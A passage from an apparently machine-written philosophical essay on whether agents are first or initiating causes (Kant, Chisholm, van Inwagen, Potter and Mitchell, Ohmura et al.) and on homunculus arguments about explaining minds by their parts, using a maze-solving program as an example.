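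Aristotle even denied that animals strictly originate their movements. A resting animal can get up when nothing has pushed it, which might suggest that motion can arise where there was none before. Aristotle answered that air and food had been acting on the animal all along. He thought that animals sleep while they digest, then wake and move once the nourishment has spread through the body. His physiology is out of date, but he was right that an animal's movement can depend on what it took in earlier, even if nothing pushes it at the time.

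### Kant's third antinomy

Immanuel Kant argued both sides of the question in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He called such a pair of arguments an antinomy because each seems to refute the opposite view.

One side holds that besides natural causes there must be a power to begin a series of events spontaneously. If there were only natural causes, every event would follow from an earlier state, which came about from a still earlier one, without end. The causes of an event would then never be complete. But the law of nature is that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, so the claim that there are only natural causes contradicts itself.

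The other side holds that nothing has the power to begin a series spontaneously. Suppose something did. Before it acted, it was in a state of not yet acting. If nothing in that state led to the action, no law connects the action with what came before. Kant thought we rely on such connections to tell experience from dreaming.

Neither argument is conclusive. Against the argument for spontaneity, someone who accepts an endless series of causes can say that each event has a sufficient cause in the state just before it, and that asking for a "complete" cause is asking for an explanation of the whole series. The argument would also establish only one spontaneous beginning, at the start of the world. Kant recognized this and said that it merely permits us to suppose others, as when someone freely gets up from a chair. The argument against spontaneity assumes that every event follows from earlier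 ones by a law, which is what a believer in spontaneity denies.

Kant proposed that both sides might be right. Natural causes govern the world as it appears to us, without exception, while the self as it is apart from appearances might still act freely. He claimed to have shown only that freedom does not contradict nature, not that anyone is free. His solution protects spontaneity by putting it outside time, so a scientist tracing the causes of a movement would never find it.

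### Chisholm's prime movers

Roderick Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, again treats a spontaneous beginning as something that happens among ordinary events. He considers a man who shoots someone. If the man is responsible, it was in his power not to shoot. Chisholm thinks the man lacked this power if earlier events caused the shot, even if they were his own beliefs and desires. But the man is also not responsible if nothing caused the shot, because then it just happened. Chisholm concludes that if the man is responsible, he himself, and not another event, caused at least one event in the action. This is agent causation, which Chisholm calls "immanent" to distinguish it from "transeunt" causation, in which one event causes another.

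Many philosophers deny that earlier causes take away the power to do otherwise. G. E. Moore suggested that "he could have done otherwise" means only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. This conditional can be true even if earlier events caused his choice. Chisholm answers that it can also be true of a man who could not have chosen otherwise, and that such a man could not have done otherwise. This is a good objection to Moore's definition, though there may be better definitions.

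Chisholm traces the staff's motion back to the motion of the hand, the muscles that moved the hand, and the events in the brain that moved the muscles. He says that the man caused some event in the brain and that no other event caused it. The man need not know about this event, just as he may not notice that he stirs the air and shifts a shadow when he picks up the staff. The difference is that the brain event helps to cause the staff's motion, while the staff's motion causes the stirring of the air. Chisholm concludes that each of us is a "prime mover unmoved", a status that some people would give only to God.

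It is hard to say what "the man caused the brain event" adds to "the brain event happened". Chisholm admits that there was nothing the man *did* to cause it. He replies that causation between events is no clearer, since it is as hard to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened".

The comparison between agent causation and event causation is only partly fair, because only event causation can be tested by removing the cause. An investigator who thinks a spark caused a fire can recreate the conditions without the spark and see whether a fire still starts. Nobody can remove a person and leave all the events inside that person as they were. It is therefore unclear what observation could distinguish a brain event caused by the person from one that had no cause. Neuroscientists such as Benjamin Libet have looked for brain activity that precedes conscious decisions, but finding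 none would fit chance just as well as agent causation.

Chisholm also has to explain how desires influence people without causing what they do. He borrows Leibniz's phrase that desires may "incline without necessitating", and describes an official who would never ask for a bribe but cannot bring himself to stop one when he learns that someone is leaving $10,000 behind the garage. On Chisholm's account, the desire inclines the official because he can resist making the payment happen but cannot resist letting it happen. That seems to be a limited compulsion rather than a gentler influence, since the desire still determines that he won't prevent the payment.

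### Timing, luck and self-creation

C. D. Broad raised the problem of timing in a 1934 lecture. Suppose a woman raises her arm at noon, and the cause is the woman herself and not any event in her. She had existed for decades before noon, so her existence does not explain why her arm went up then. Broad thought that only an event, something that happens at a particular time, could explain that. Aristotle argued similarly about the heavens that a mover that never changes produces a motion that never changes, and that things that move only sometimes need a mover that changes. By that reasoning, Chisholm's agent, who undergoes no change in causing the brain event, should cause it always or never.

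The best reply to Broad is that events can explain an action's timing without being its whole cause. If Amelie hears on Tuesday that tickets are cheap, the news explains why she uses her power to act on Tuesday. Randolph Clarke has proposed that an agent and events, such as her having certain reasons, can cause an action together. This answers Broad, but it leaves the agent a smaller role in the explanation, and it doesn't explain why Amelie bought her ticket at noon rather than at five past. A defender can accept that gap, since physicists accept that nothing fixes when a radium atom decays, but then her choice begins to look just as random.

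Peter van Inwagen developed this worry in 2000. Alice is free to lie, but tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, a thousand times. If nothing settles her choice in advance, Alice will lie in some of the replays, perhaps in about half. Anyone who watched enough of them would conclude that what she does next is a matter of chance. Van Inwagen thinks that it does not help to add that Alice herself causes each outcome, because everything about her was the same before each one. (He still believes in free will, and calls it a mystery.)

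A defender can reply that Alice can control whether she tells the truth even if the chance that she does is 50%. In every replay she has reasons for both options, weighs them, and acts on one. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) defends a view of this kind, based on a model of how people deliberate. On that model, physics leaves more than one action open to the agent, and she has enough control over which one she takes that her choice is not a matter of luck.

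The reply makes it plausible that Alice acts for her own reasons in every replay, but it does not explain why she tells the truth in one replay and lies in the next. Van Inwagen's story therefore leaves open the possibility that Alice is a first cause, but it casts doubt on whether being one would give her more control than she would have if her reasons had determined her choice.

Galen Strawson objects that people could be truly responsible for their actions only if they had created themselves. People act as they do because of the way they are, so to be truly responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for the way they are, at least mentally. For that, they would have to have chosen to be that way, and they would have made that choice because of the way they were before. The regress could end only in a self that made itself from nothing. Strawson thinks the argument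 works whether or not earlier events determine our actions.

Chisholm's lecture touches on a similar problem. An ancient author wrote in praise of Cato that he was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that this praises Cato's constitution, which Cato did not make. Chisholm answers that Cato had the power to do wrong but never used it. This denies Strawson's first step, because on Chisholm's view people can act against the way they are.

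Another reply, associated with Alfred Mele, is that responsibility can start very small in childhood and grow with practice, so people don't need to be responsible for their whole character before they can be responsible for anything. Strawson can still ask where the child's first choice came from. His regress argument is a stronger objection to ultimate responsibility than to first causes, because something could start a chain of causes without having made itself. But if Strawson is right, starting the chain would not give people the kind of responsibility Chisholm wanted it to provide.

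### Bruiger's first cause

Bruiger argues for a first cause without relying on responsibility. If efficient causes only pass on what came from outside a system, then when we widen the system to include that source, the wider system needs another source outside it. When the system is the whole universe, there is no outside from which a first cause could act, and Bruiger calls this a contradiction that scientists will have to face.

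The contradiction arises only if the universe needs an outside source, and Bruiger hasn't shown that it does. Each part of the universe might be set in motion by another part without anything setting the whole in motion. If the past is infinite, each event can have an earlier cause. If the past had a beginning, the first state may have had no cause, and nothing suggests that such a state would have to be an agent. Bruiger says that a first cause puts "the mental" outside the boundary of the system, but a first cause need not be mental. Even if God set the universe in motion, that would not make a fly or a woman a first cause.

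Bruiger's own remarks also support different answers. In the paper, Bruiger describes an organism's agency as a first cause, and in an online discussion of an essay on teleology he or she defines agency as original cause, in contrast to running water that carves a canal. But the paper also describes agents as "initiating (if not ultimately first) causes", and adds that causes in the brain and body run in circles, so some sequences of cause and effect there have no beginning or end. If so, a chain of efficient causes does not need a first cause outside the system.

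Causal loops do not make the organism a first cause either. When a signal travels round a loop of neurons, its return to the starting point is a new, later event with an earlier cause. The loop itself formed as the organism grew, and it stops if the organism starves. Bruiger's most defensible position is that agents are initiating causes. That still does not explain how agents came from things that were not agents, a question Bruiger agreed in the same discussion is unresolved.

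### Three senses of origin

People who say that an action "came from" an agent may mean that the agent was a first cause, that it was an initiating cause, or only that its behaviour depended more on its inner state than on its input at the time.

A set mousetrap, a bacterium and a simple computer program show how these differ. Suppose the program prints a random-looking series of moves and reads nothing while it runs. It calculates the moves from a starting number, called a seed, which it takes from the computer's clock. The same seed always gives the same moves.

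| System | First cause? | Initiating cause? | More inner state than present input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set mousetrap | No, someone set it | No, the mouse's touch starts it | Yes for the force of the snap, no for its timing |
| Bacterium | No sign of it | Yes, it swims and turns without an outside trigger | Partly, since the cell's condition and the signal both matter |
| Program with a random seed | No, the seed came from the clock | Yes, but only once someone has started it | Yes, entirely |

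Identifying agents by their use of their own energy would wrongly include a mousetrap, because the energy of its snap comes from the spring and not from the mouse. Unlike a bacterium, though, the trap does nothing until something touches it. A bacterium also responds differently to the same signal at different times. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that the state of the cell's metabolism changes how it reacts to nearby food.

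The program depends on its inner state more completely than the bacterium does, but it is a much worse candidate for an agent because it would print the same moves whatever the maze looked like. Independence from present input is therefore easy to achieve and, by itself, little evidence of agency.

### Agent causation in living things

Potter and Mitchell want to show that a whole organism can cause things without breaking any law of physics. They propose eight criteria, which different organisms can meet to different degrees, and use them to answer three ways of explaining the agent away:

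- *The environment does the causing.* An organism has a boundary and keeps itself out of balance with its surroundings (thermodynamic autonomy). It maintains itself over time (persistence), and it is active without outside prompting (endogenous activity). In the human brain, the extra activity that a task produces is typically only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.
- *Some part of the organism does the causing.* The parts affect one another so much that no single part or pathway settles what happens (holistic integration).
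- *The smallest particles do the causing.* Quantum physics gives only probabilities for what the particles will do next (low-level indeterminacy). Many arrangements of particles can also make up the same larger pattern, and often only the pattern matters to the outcome (multiple realisability).

The remaining criteria, historicity and agent-level normativity, introduce reasons into the explanation. A pattern of activity has its effect because of what it has meant for the organism and its ancestors. For example, a food chemical is good for a bacterium, and the bacterium moves towards it because its ancestors survived by doing so.

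These criteria describe an initiating cause, not a first one. The organism's inner activity depends on food, as Aristotle said, and its reasons come from a history that began before it existed. Indeterminacy does reduce how far the past determines what happens, but Potter and Mitchell treat it as necessary and not sufficient for agency, since many random events have nothing to do with agents. They claim that outside events influence an organism without determining what it does, not that organisms escape earlier causes.

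Chisholm used "agent causation" to mean that the agent causes something that no event causes, whereas Potter and Mitchell think the agent's causing consists of events throughout a well-integrated body. Their version is much easier to believe, partly because it is a weaker claim. They say that this kind of agent causation is not enough for free will, which they think also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

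### The 2026 formalisation

In January 2026, three researchers at the University of Tokyo tried to define an agent that starts its own acts in mathematical terms. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, distinguish four levels of agency:

1. *Goal-directedness*
2. *Goal-switching*
3. *Goal-generating*
4. *Agent-determinism*, in which the agent follows a law of its own that the laws of its parts do not settle

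They think that debates about free will and morality usually concern the fourth level, and that nobody had yet given it a formal definition.

They begin with the idea that a higher-level state *supervenes* on a lower-level one, which means that the higher cannot change unless the lower does. Imagine a tiny network with two adjustable settings, *m* and *n*. The setting *m* fixes a function A, which multiplies any number by *m*, and *n* fixes a function B, which adds *n*. A and B supervene on the settings. With some extra variables left out, the main definitions are as follows:

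- *Epiphenomenon.* Let x stand for the lower-level states and X for what supervenes on them, so that X = b(x). If the next lower-level state depends only on the present one, x(t+1) = p(x(t)), then X is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it has no effects of its own. It does not help to write X into the law p, because anyone can replace it with b(x).
- *Supervenient cause.* A list, c, specifies which functions to combine and in what order. A pair of such lists gives the two sides of an equation, such as AB = BA. The lists change by a law of their own, c(T+1) = P(c(T)), and a change in them is a supervenient cause.
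- *Feedback error.* This is the difference between the two sides of the equation for a given input.
- *Supervenient causation.* The lower level adjusts itself to reduce the error, so that x(t+1) = p(x(t), error). A change in the lists can then lead to a change in x.

Suppose that *m* is 3, *n* is 2 and the input is 1. Adding and then multiplying gives 9, while multiplying and then adding gives 5, so the error is 4. The network adjusts *m* until the error disappears, at *m* = 1, and then stops. Then the lists change, and the new equation requires that multiplying twice give the same result as adding once. The two sides are now 1 and 3, so the network starts adjusting its settings again. According to Ohmura and colleagues, an act begins in this way, when the system moves because its target changed from within. In their account, the law P, which changed the target, plays the role of the "I".

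The lists are not a function of the settings, so the lists can change first and the settings can follow. Ohmura and colleagues think this gives the higher level real causal power, and that Kim's exclusion argument fails because it overlooks such systems. They also say that the system's behaviour does not follow from lower-level laws alone.

That is true if "lower level" means only the settings. But something physical has to store the lists and change them. The two senior researchers, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, accept this in a later paper, *Causal Stance* (2026). They say that the higher level includes further physical parts, which select and order the functions, and that the model is fully deterministic when described in the language of physics. Each change in the lists then has earlier causes, including the lists' own previous state.

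Their defence is that the equations of physics do not specify which of two related quantities is the cause. People can change a thermometer's reading by changing the temperature, but not the temperature by changing the reading, and a theory of causes must include this difference. Similarly, in their model, changing the lists changes the settings, but not the reverse. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the lists are causes, but it does not make them first causes, because a deterministic model could not contain a first cause after its starting state.

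Even the independence of the lists is limited. Ohmura and colleagues say that the "I" changes its targets in the light of past and present experience, so experience must somehow affect P. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) makes the connection closer by applying the model to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In fast thinking, the brain adjusts its neurons to satisfy an equation. In slow thinking, it reduces the error by choosing different equations, so the choice of equation responds to an error that depends partly on the neurons. This sounds closer to how a sensible person thinks than a law unaffected by events would be, but it is self-regulation at two levels, each responding to the other.

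Ohmura and colleagues' definition of agent-determinism, the highest of their four levels, may also be too easy to meet. If P were only a timer that swapped two equations every hour, the lists would change by their own law and the settings would follow. This seems to be goal-switching at most, but it would meet the definition. To exclude the timer, they would need to explain how a system comes to have goals that mean something to it, which they acknowledge is not yet clear.

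## Arguments about giving goals to the parts of a mind

People often explain what someone does by saying that something inside that person does the same thing. For example, they might say that a woman sees a page because something in her brain looks at the picture from her eyes, or that she chooses between two options because something in her brain picks one. Philosophers call such an inner looker or chooser a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

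We also have to explain how the little man sees. If he sees because a smaller man in his own head looks at what arrives there, the explanation never ends. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, reports the philosopher Anthony Kenny's remark that Descartes warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes inside the brain, looking at the images from the first. Descartes then suggested that the soul might look at them, which is much the same mistake. Similarly, if a little demon fetches our memories, it needs a memory of its own to know where it put them.

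Even without the endless series, a little man explains nothing if his ability is the one that needed explaining. María Ayelén Sánchez, in the journal Metafísica y Persona (2017), describes the usual argument against such an inner agent as a dilemma. Either the inner agent acts because of a further agent inside it, or it starts its actions by itself. If the second explanation is good enough for the inner agent, it is good enough for the whole person, and the inner agent is unnecessary.

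The behaviourist psychologists of the early and middle twentieth century avoided the regress by leaving out inner representations, so their explanations didn't need anyone to read them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), critics replied that behaviourists relied on mental states without admitting it. For example, they kept their rats well below normal weight so that they could assume the rats wanted the food. The regress returned when psychologists brought back inner states. In his textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which Sánchez quotes, Ulric Neisser asks who selects and uses all the information that a mind stores, and whether it is "a little man in the head". He hoped that computer programs would suggest a better answer.

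### Fodor's little man

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, tells a story about how people tie their shoes. A little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone means to tie their shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button on a control panel labelled with that instruction. The button sets off wheels, cogs and levers that make the left hand take hold of the lace. He follows the remaining instructions in the same way until he reads the word "end", and then he puts the book back.

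Fodor told this story to defend this kind of explanation, though it sounds like a parody. He argued that the instructions provide the explanation because they specify which movements make up the task and in what order, which "a little man ties the shoes" would not do. Psychologists could not yet describe the abilities that apply the instructions, so the little man temporarily stands in for them. Fodor added that the library has pamphlets on particular tasks, such as speaking Latin, but none called *Being Intelligent*.

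This is a fair defence of the book, but the book doesn't explain how the man reads English or finds the right button. Fodor therefore considers adding helpers. The little man could ring a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, and the foreman could have workers under him. One worker searches the input for traces of shoelace. Another only bends and straightens the fingers of the left hand, which is much less mysterious than reading.

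### Less and less clever homunculi

The psychologist Fred Attneave had already defended homunculi along these lines in 1961. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) attacks the idea and quotes him at length. Attneave thought that a regress follows only if the homunculus has to do everything. There could even be one homunculus inside another, as long as each had some functions that the one inside it lacked. At the bottom, he thought, each kind of behaviour must have at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it.

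Dennett developed the idea in the 1970s, using artificial intelligence as his model. For example, a programmer who wants a computer to understand a story begins by describing the task in terms of goals and information. The programmer then divides it into smaller tasks, such as recognising one thing or ignoring another, and gives each to an imaginary member of a committee. Each member is itself a committee of less clever members. The division stops when the members only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, because a machine can do that. Dennett says these homunculi have then been "discharged". William Lycan, who called this approach homuncular functionalism, describes the members as "more specialized and less talented" than the person they belong to.

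Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three conditions that such an explanation is supposed to meet:

1. *Different tasks.* No part may have the same ability that the explanation is meant to explain.
2. *Simpler tasks.* Each part's task must take less intelligence than the task of the whole.
3. *An end to intelligence.* The division must continue until it reaches parts whose tasks take no intelligence at all.

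Fodor's story shows why the first two conditions are separate. Fodor calls the foreman's supervising a "microcosm" of supervising the tying of a shoe, so it comes close to breaking the first condition. The little man's reading meets the first condition because it is a different task from tying shoes, but it breaks the second because reading is harder. Many children can tie their shoes before they can read a manual. The third condition is needed because tasks that became only a little simpler each time might never reach one that a switch could do, just as the series ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrinks forever without reaching zero.

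### From a route-finder to a switch

The mazes described earlier make a good exercise for this method. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested is a poor place to start, because its abilities come from training and nobody assigned a task to each of its parts. But a programmer could easily write a short program for the same mazes. Its overall task is to reach the goal square by the shortest route, and it could have three main parts:

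- A map-reader turns the text of the grid into a list of walls and open cells.
- A distance-marker writes 0 in the goal square, 1 in every open cell next to it, 2 in every unnumbered open cell next to those, and so on.
- A chooser picks the neighbouring cell with the lowest number, and the program moves there.

Suppose the program is six steps from the goal and has a wall above it. The cell on its left has the number 5, and the cells on its right and below it have the number 7. The chooser picks the left cell. To do this it needs only a comparer, which takes two numbers at a time and indicates which is smaller.

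The comparer doesn't need to understand numbers. In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111. The comparer checks the digits from left to right until they differ, and the number with a 0 in that place is smaller. Here the first digits are both 1 and the second digits are 0 and 1, so 101 is smaller. To detect that difference, the comparer needs a logic gate that outputs 1 when its first input is 0 and its second is 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate consists of a few transistors, which are switches that pass or block a current depending on a voltage.

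| Part | Task | Does the task mention the goal square? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Reach the goal square by the shortest route | Yes |
| Distance-marker | Number the cells by their distance from the goal square | Yes |
| Chooser | Pick the neighbouring cell with the lowest number | No |
| Comparer | Find the smaller of two numbers | No |
| Logic gate | Output 1 only if the inputs are 0 and 1, in that order | No |
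| Switch | Pass a current at one voltage and block it at another | No |

The tasks are all different and get simpler, and nobody would call the switch intelligent. The chooser can be simple because the distance-marker has already done most of the computation. Dennett similarly argued that in vision, the more the early stages interpret a signal, the less clever the later stages that use it need to be. Nizami objects that this is backwards, since physiologists expect the cleverer processing to happen deeper in the brain. That may be right about brains, but in this program the last part to act is one of the simplest.

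### Where the goal disappears

Anyone who says the program "can be explained without goals" should specify which part they mean and which fact about it. A voltage explains why a certain switch passed a current, and the goal square adds nothing to that explanation. But the useful explanation of why the program went left when the goal was above it is that left was the shortest way round the wall. A list of every voltage would also account for the move, but it would not show that the program would have gone right if the gap in the wall had been on the other side.

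The parts in between are less clear-cut. The comparer's purpose is to find the smaller number. It isn't trying to reach the goal square, and it would work just as well in a program that sorted exam marks. An engineer would mention its purpose to explain why a comparer with a loose wire is faulty. In the terms used earlier, that explanation is teleological but not intentional. Even a switch has a purpose in this thin sense, because someone put it there to do something. Robert Cummins and others have tried to define such functions by what a part contributes to the abilities of the whole.

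This shows that, in at least one machine, the parts of a goal-directed system don't all need goals of their own. The program as a whole tends towards the square and changes its route when the walls change, but most of its parts do neither. It would be a mistake to argue that the switches must want to reach the square because the program seeks it, or that the program can't have a goal because no switch has one.

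#### Neurons as small agents

The program divides neatly into parts because a programmer wrote it that way, but the brain may not divide so neatly. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that Dennett's own later version of the theory suggests that dividing people's abilities into simpler ones may lead to different levels than starting with neurons and working up.

Dennett (2008) wrote in *Competition in the brain* that he had changed his mind about how to handle the temptation to put a little man in the brain. In an interview with Big Think, he still called it progress to divide a person into smaller agents with their own agendas, but thought it was a mistake to imagine them as a series of Russian dolls. A post called *dennett on the selfish neuron etc* quotes him saying that we should think of single neurons as "micro-agents" and ask "what's in it for them?" He was impressed by how readily the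 brain reorganises itself. If people wear a blindfold for eight weeks, their visual cortex starts to adapt to Braille and touch. Dennett compares the neurons there to people who have lost their jobs and are eager for other work.

The blindfold result is weak evidence that neurons want anything, because the visual cortex might change in the same way if neurons simply strengthened whichever connections were active. But Dennett has a point that a neuron is a living cell. Like a bacterium and unlike a transistor, it can starve. If a bacterium's swimming is goal-directed, some of what a neuron does may be too.

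In that case, smaller parts would not always be further from having goals. A circuit that compares two signals might have no goal beyond its function, while the cells in it had goals related to staying alive. This would not bring back the regress, because a neuron that tries to stay alive is not trying to tie a shoe, and its behaviour may have a chemical explanation.

### Does the intelligence really run out?

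Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett cheat by redefining the homunculus. In Nizami's view, a homunculus is by definition as capable as whatever contains it, so a less clever one is not a homunculus, and changing the definition does not solve the problem. They do change the definition, but they do so deliberately, proposing a different kind of homunculus because the old kind leads to a regress. Nizami also objects that neurons are not inside other neurons, as the nested homunculi would have to be. This takes the nesting too literally, because the comparer is "inside" the chooser only in the way that a sales team is inside a company.

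Joseph Margolis made a better objection in his 1980 criticism of Dennett, which Nizami quotes. However simple the last homunculi are, we still describe them in terms of information and purposes. They say yes or no, or they pick the larger number, as people do. Margolis thinks Dennett has shown how to divide intelligent states into simpler intelligent states, but not how to get from those to states with no intelligence. Another critic says the idea of a "completely stupid" knower contradicts itself.

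A possible reply is that "It knows that 5 is less than 7" is a convenient description of the comparer, which the account of the digits completely replaces without mentioning knowing. There is no last knower who is also completely stupid, because the word "knows" is no longer needed before we reach the simplest parts. This reply works for finding a route through a maze, but Margolis wanted Dennett to show that a person's *conscious* abilities divide up in this way with nothing left over, and no program for solving mazes could show that.

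### Bennett and Hacker's objection

In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to using mental words for parts of the body. They hold that only a whole animal can see, believe or decide. Someone who says that a brain decides commits what they call the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. They base this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind. They consider this a point about what the words mean, so no experiment could show that a brain decides. Balderas Rosas explains that they think the practice leads to bad arguments, such as concluding that a person's brain sees because the person does, though they don't think it is strictly a fallacy in itself.

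Bennett and Hacker made exceptions for scientists who use a mental word as a metaphor, by analogy, in a derived sense, or as a separate technical term that happens to be spelled the same way. Dennett replied that parts of the brain have diluted versions of mental abilities, which he called "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" abilities. He thought that some parts of the brain do something quite like deciding, and that research can discover how similar it is. Bennett and Hacker rejected the diluted sense. They argued that we judge what people believe by what they say and do, and a brain can't say or do those things.

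They are right that a brain region doesn't believe in the full sense that Paris is in France, but it is less clear that this matters to Dennett. Balderas Rosas argues that when a theorist applies a mental word to a part of the brain, the word describes the part's job. It serves as a label until someone discovers how the part does the job, and then it can be dropped. The comparer "decides which number is smaller" in this sense.

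Saying that part of a mind decides something is therefore harmless if someone can replace the word with a description of how that part works. Suppose someone explains why a man resigned by saying that his frontal lobe decided he should. If they can describe how that part of the brain weighs one option against another, the word "decided" does no harm. If they can't, they have only moved the decision from the man to his frontal lobe, which repeats the little man mistake. Bennett and Hacker's warning is useful against the second kind of explanation, but it does not rule out the first.

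### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that the homunculi had never been discharged, even from computers. In a passage that Nizami quotes, he wrote that without the homunculus there is "no computation, just an electronic circuit". In his view, a circuit computes only if someone treats its states as symbols. He thought that theorists treat the brain as if an agent inside it were using it to compute, but that they supply this agent themselves.

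The logic gate in the maze program shows what he means. It outputs 1 only if its inputs are 0 and 1, in that order. But nothing physical about the gate makes a high voltage a 1. If an engineer reads high voltages as 0 and low ones as 1, the same gate outputs 0 only if its inputs are 1 and 0, in that order. This is a different logical operation, so which one the gate performs depends on how the engineer reads the voltages.

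Searle's argument affects how we describe the parts more than how the whole behaves. Suppose the program steers a toy robot through a real maze. Relabelling the voltages changes what we say the gate computes, but the robot still turns left at the wall and reaches the far corner. If someone moves the wall, the robot finds another way round. These facts don't depend on how anybody reads the voltages, and they support the claim that the robot is goal-directed. Searle could accept this and still deny that the numbers inside the robot are *about* distances, except to the people who use it.

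### Figdor's planets and atoms

Figdor rejects homuncular functionalism and thinks that parts may have the same mental abilities as the whole, so attributing those abilities to them is not a fallacy. Bennett and Hacker think that parts never have these abilities, and Dennett thinks that they have weaker versions.

Scientists often ascribe the same ability to a thing and to its parts. In an example that Figdor takes from Elliott Sober, planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms. A piano string vibrates, and so do its molecules. Nobody thinks that these claims lead to a regress. Figdor concludes that ascribing an ability to both a whole and its parts is harmless in general, and that anyone who thinks the mind is an exception has to show why. There is also no good general reason why the parts must be less clever than the whole. Freud explained simple behaviour by a very complicated unconscious,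 and many psychologists have rejected his theory, but not because it made the unconscious too clever.

According to Figdor, rotation isn't mysterious because we are familiar with it from spinning tops and ballerinas, and because we have equations for telling whether something too large or too small to watch is rotating. Figdor argues that psychology now meets both conditions, because we know about deciding from our own case and psychologists have mathematical models of it.

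The main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In this model, when someone has to report whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face, evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold for one answer. This explains why people make more mistakes when they have to answer quickly. Researchers have since used the model to study decisions by fruit flies. Figdor considers the model objective because nobody could know in advance that it would apply to flies. If a model of this kind turned out to fit a group of neurons, the neurons might be deciding in the same sense as the person. Figdor thinks only that "parts of men can, in principle, do what men do", not that neurons are little men.

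The planet shows that a whole and its parts can share an ability, but it is a poor example of explaining the whole by its parts. Atomic nuclei spin in all directions, so their spins mostly cancel out and contribute next to nothing to the planet's rotation. A crowd moving towards an exit is a better example, because the crowd moves only if the people in it do. The explanation isn't circular, because we can go on to explain how each person walks. In a related distinction that Nizami quotes, Sober says that a clever homunculus might explain why someone sees a certain page now but could not explain what seeing is.

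Figdor has therefore shown that the first two conditions are too strict. A part can have the same ability as the whole, or even a greater one, and still help to explain something. But a weaker version of the third condition still holds. Figdor expects scientists to explain how things come to have an ability at every level where it is found. At the lowest of these levels, the explanation must rely on parts that lack the ability, since otherwise there would be a lower level. An explanation of deciding, for example, may include several levels of parts that decide, but it must eventually reach parts that don't.

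The fit of an equation may also be weaker evidence that something decides than that something rotates. The mathematics of drift and diffusion fits a speck of dust in a narrow channel of water very well. A slight current carries the speck towards one wall, while the water jostles it at random, until it touches one wall or the other, but the speck isn't deciding anything. Figdor admits that a word may not keep its meaning when a model is applied to a new subject, and could add that the dust has no evidence to assess and no answer to get right. That seems correct, but then the notion of evidence distinguishes the neurons from the dust, and that notion doesn't come from the equations.

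### Bruiger's sub-agents

All the views discussed so far hold that an explanation should at some point describe the parts from the outside. Bruiger (2018), in *How the Brain Makes Up the Mind*, thinks that describing them this way is why scientists cannot explain consciousness. According to Bruiger, they would have to take the point of view of the organism and its "sub-agents". This means treating the brain's subsystems as agents and first causes, and asking what the world is like for them and what they need to do.

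Bruiger suggests doing this by imagining someone in a sealed, windowless room. Streams of numbers come in from sensors, and the room has controls whose effects the person doesn't know. Some uses of the controls end the game. The person can begin by trial and error, then build a theory that predicts which controls change which numbers, and finally turn the theory into a picture that is easy to use. In time the person will take the picture for the outside world. Bruiger thinks the brain is in much the same position inside the skull.

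In Bruiger's theory, the user of the picture is an executive function, which resembles the head of a company. Subsystems report to it, and it plans ahead and takes over when routine responses fail. For example, when someone touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand away before they feel much. The lingering pain then makes the executive look after the injured hand and avoid the stove in future. The executive also has to decide what is there, even on poor evidence, so that the organism can act. Bruiger suggests that this is why people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube as definitely facing one way at any moment, not as probably facing that way.

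Bruiger gives two reasons why this doesn't lead to a regress, even though it looks like a homunculus watching a screen. The first is that it would be pointless for a subsystem to display to itself the information it gives the executive, so the subsystems need no screens of their own. The second is that the homunculus is the investigator, who imagines being the brain, rather than a part of the brain. Bruiger adopts this as a method, although Searle made a similar observation as an accusation.

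The method is useful for working out, as an engineer might, what an executive would have to do, but much less useful for explaining why doing it feels like anything. The person in the sealed room and the investigator who imagines being there are both conscious from the start, so the exercise can't show how a brain becomes conscious. Bruiger concedes that some readers will find the account circular and that science as it stands could not accept it as a solution.

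Some evidence also counts against Bruiger's claim that there should be "only one boss who decides". Sánchez describes a good deal of research that has led psychologists to divide executive control into several processes. They once placed it in the frontal lobes, but some patients with damage there have no trouble with planning and self-control, while some patients without such damage do. These findings fit control by several processes better than control by a single executive, though they don't rule out that something in the brain coordinates the rest.

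Sánchez's dilemma also applies to the claim that subsystems are first causes. If the executive can start an action with no earlier cause, the whole organism presumably could too, and the executive would be unnecessary. If it can't, its decisions have causes that an investigator can look for from the outside. Bruiger seems to accept this when he reports, in the same paper, that people become aware of starting a voluntary action only after the brain processes that caused it.

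## Theories that derive goals from ordinary causes

The maze program heads for the goal square, although none of its switches has a goal. Several theories are meant to explain how ordinary causes can produce something with a goal. Some define a goal as an outcome that a whole system tends towards, while others define a function, which is what a part is for. Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart may be for pumping blood without aiming at anything.

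A human heart and a thermostat's temperature sensor are good test cases for these theories because most people would say that both are for something but neither wants anything.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The feedback theory came out of anti-aircraft research during the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between their current state and a target.

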